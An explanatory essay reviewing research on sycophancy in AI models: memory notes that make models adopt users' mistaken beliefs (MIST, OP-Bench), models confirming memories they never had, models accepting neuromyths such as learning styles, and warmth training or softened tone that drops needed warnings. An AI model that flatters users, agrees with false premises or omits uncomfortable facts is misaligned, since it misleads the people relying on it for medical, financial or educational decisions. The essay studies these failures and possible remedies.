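Systems usually build profiles by condensing earlier conversations, which can cause problems. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MIST, a benchmark of 598 questions about science, medicine and moral choices. Each question is paired with an invented conversation in which the user reveals a mistaken belief that points to the wrong answer.

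The researchers compared two ways of giving a model that conversation. In one, the model received the full chat history. In the other, one of three commercial memory systems extracted short notes from the conversation, and the model received only the notes. They measured sycophancy as

(correct answers that changed to the user's error) / (answers that were correct with no earlier conversation).

If a model gets 180 questions right on its own but switches to the user's error on nine of them, its rate is 9/180, or 5%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

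| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Suppose Ruth says that her rate cap freezes her payment, and the assistant explains that it doesn't. The full history contains both statements, but a memory system that draws mainly on users' messages might store only "Ruth has a rate cap that freezes her payment". A month later, the assistant reads the note without the correction.

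Several comparisons support this explanation. When the researchers kept the wording that introduces memories but replaced the notes with the full conversation, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 31.2% to 21.4%. Conversation summaries of any length also produced less sycophancy than notes, so the problem isn't just that notes are short. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it dropped to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. Ruth would be much less likely to get a sycophantic answer later if she replied "I see, so it can still go up" than if she silently moved on to her next question.

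The very high rates are all for moral choices, where the correct answer was the one most people in an earlier study would have endorsed. A model may treat a note about a user's moral principle as a request to apply it, which isn't always flattery. On science and medicine, the notes raised GPT-5.2's rate by less than three points. This is a smaller problem, but still serious if the question is about a drug dose.

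Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0, which had a rate of 41.0% on the moral questions in that experiment. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%. The last two also slightly improved the model's score on a separate test of recall, but neither is ready for use. To include the assistant's side, the researchers relabelled its messages as the user's, so some notes recorded its corrections as the user's beliefs. The summary method had no way to reconcile old information with new.

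Memory can make an assistant irritating as well as wrong. *OP-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,700 questions by Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), divides over-personalization into three kinds:

- Irrelevance means bringing up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. Some of the questions are bait, since they resemble the user's interests without being about the user.
- Repetition means using the same memories over and over, so that different questions get similar answers.
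- Sycophancy means accepting the user's false facts, taking their side in a dispute regardless of the circumstances, or confirming memories that the system doesn't have.

The last of these would happen if Ruth wrote "as I told you, my job is guaranteed for life" and the assistant agreed that she had, although she had never mentioned it. The assistant might then recommend the variable loan based on a conversation that never took place.

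Every memory system Hu and colleagues tested made over-personalization worse, lowering overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without memory. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false facts fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44. The systems retrieved memories even for questions unrelated to the user, and the models gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Hu and colleagues also tested filtering or compressing memories before the model used them, but the most effective filters often made the assistant worse at remembering things it should have used.

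### When a question assumes that learning styles are real

The evidence closest to cognitive style concerns teachers. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on 20 popular misconceptions about the brain and learning. One was that people learn better in their preferred learning style, which 93% of British teachers in an earlier survey believed.

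The researchers first asked whether each statement was true. Then they asked for practical help in a way that assumed the myth was true, such as requesting teaching resources that would raise the achievement of "my visual learners". They repeated these practical questions twice, once adding a request for scientific evidence and once adding a request to correct unsupported assumptions. They asked each model every version 14 times. The table shows how often the models failed to identify the myth.

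| Kind of question | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Practical question that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| The same, asking for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| The same, asking for corrections | 24% | 21% | 14% |

The models often had the information to reject a myth but didn't use it when a question assumed the myth was true. Asking them for evidence helped only a little, perhaps because a model can find research on diagrams without checking whether visual learners exist. Asking them for corrections worked much better.

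Some of the failures may not have been flattery. A teacher who asks for visual resources may simply get visual resources, and good diagrams help most students. But two of the researchers, Moeller and Spitzer, report in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (2025) that ChatGPT often built its answers on the flawed premise, for instance by suggesting activities for "visual learners". A teacher who reads such an answer has more reason to keep sorting students by style.

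The instruction to correct assumptions may also make models object to assumptions that are true. The study couldn't detect this because every practical question contained a misconception, so a model that objected to everything would have had a perfect score. Before making the instruction a default, a developer should test it on questions whose assumptions are true. The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, and newer models may do better without the instruction.

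An assistant that tailors answers by learning style has the same problem before the user types anything, because a profile that includes the label "visual learner" already contains the myth. If a student with that label asks whether to skip the assigned reading and watch videos instead, the profile appears to support a choice that could leave the student unprepared for the exam.

### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

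Defenders of tailoring can reply that all these failures involve what an assistant says, whereas tailoring by style should change only how it says it. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 rule that facts should not vary with the phrasing of a question.

This works well when a designer can say in advance what every answer must contain. For a variable-rate loan, that would be the starting payment and the points about later rises that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tells borrowers to check. Colin could get these in a table, and Ruth in sentences that acknowledge her worry and suggest how much to set aside each month. Anyone could check both answers against the list of required points.

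When there is no such list, the assistant could first write an answer without seeing the profile, then adjust the tone and check that nothing important was lost. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that models could detect sycophancy by comparing an answer with one written without context. This can fail because the first answer may be sycophantic too. Even with no context, 30% to 73% of replies in their study found no fault with people whom the Reddit forum had blamed.

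Tone and substance are harder to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes, even though they weren't trained to be less accurate. The increase was larger when users stated what they believed.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that training a model to be pleasant can also make it too agreeable. They had a language model write grading criteria for pleasant qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such qualities, the researchers then trained a small model on criteria that emphasized either the quality or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria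 emphasized the qualities and 36.9% when they emphasized the opposites. The researchers had picked qualities that were likely to have this effect, and a random selection gave mixed results. A company can therefore train for a kind tone without training for agreement, but it has to check whether its criteria for kindness also reward agreement.

It is also easier to stop a model from mentioning personal details needlessly than to stop it from favouring the answer the user wants. Wang and colleagues told models to consider whether they needed the user's information before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 21.5 to 81.0 out of 100, but its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0. With no information about the user, it scored 55.1 for resisting sycophancy. Given such an instruction, an assistant might stop mentioning Ruth's anxiety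 but still lean towards what she hoped to hear.

Small edits that soften an answer's tone can also gradually remove a warning. "If rates rise by two points, you will pay $1,870 a month" might become "your payment could go up, but the cap limits how far". The second version is true and kinder, but it omits the figure Ruth needs to check her budget. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it sycophantic for a model to leave out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. By that standard, the second version is sycophantic if the assistant dropped the figure because of Ruth's anxiety.

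Some messages are unwelcome however the assistant words them. If Ruth can't afford the highest payment, she needs to understand that, and if the answer's tone leaves her feeling fine about the loan, she probably hasn't. The assistant can also praise her for keeping a budget, but it still has to tell her that a budget without insurance or repairs doesn't work.

An answer's tone can change what people believe even when every fact is kept, because readers may skim past a figure surrounded by reassurance. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning anxious borrowers to read the same figures in a plain or a gentle tone, then asking them for the highest payment and whether they could afford it. The gentle version would be the better explanation if it helped more of them keep reading and answer correctly. If fewer of them knew the figure afterwards, the gentle tone would have changed the substance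 of the advice they took away.
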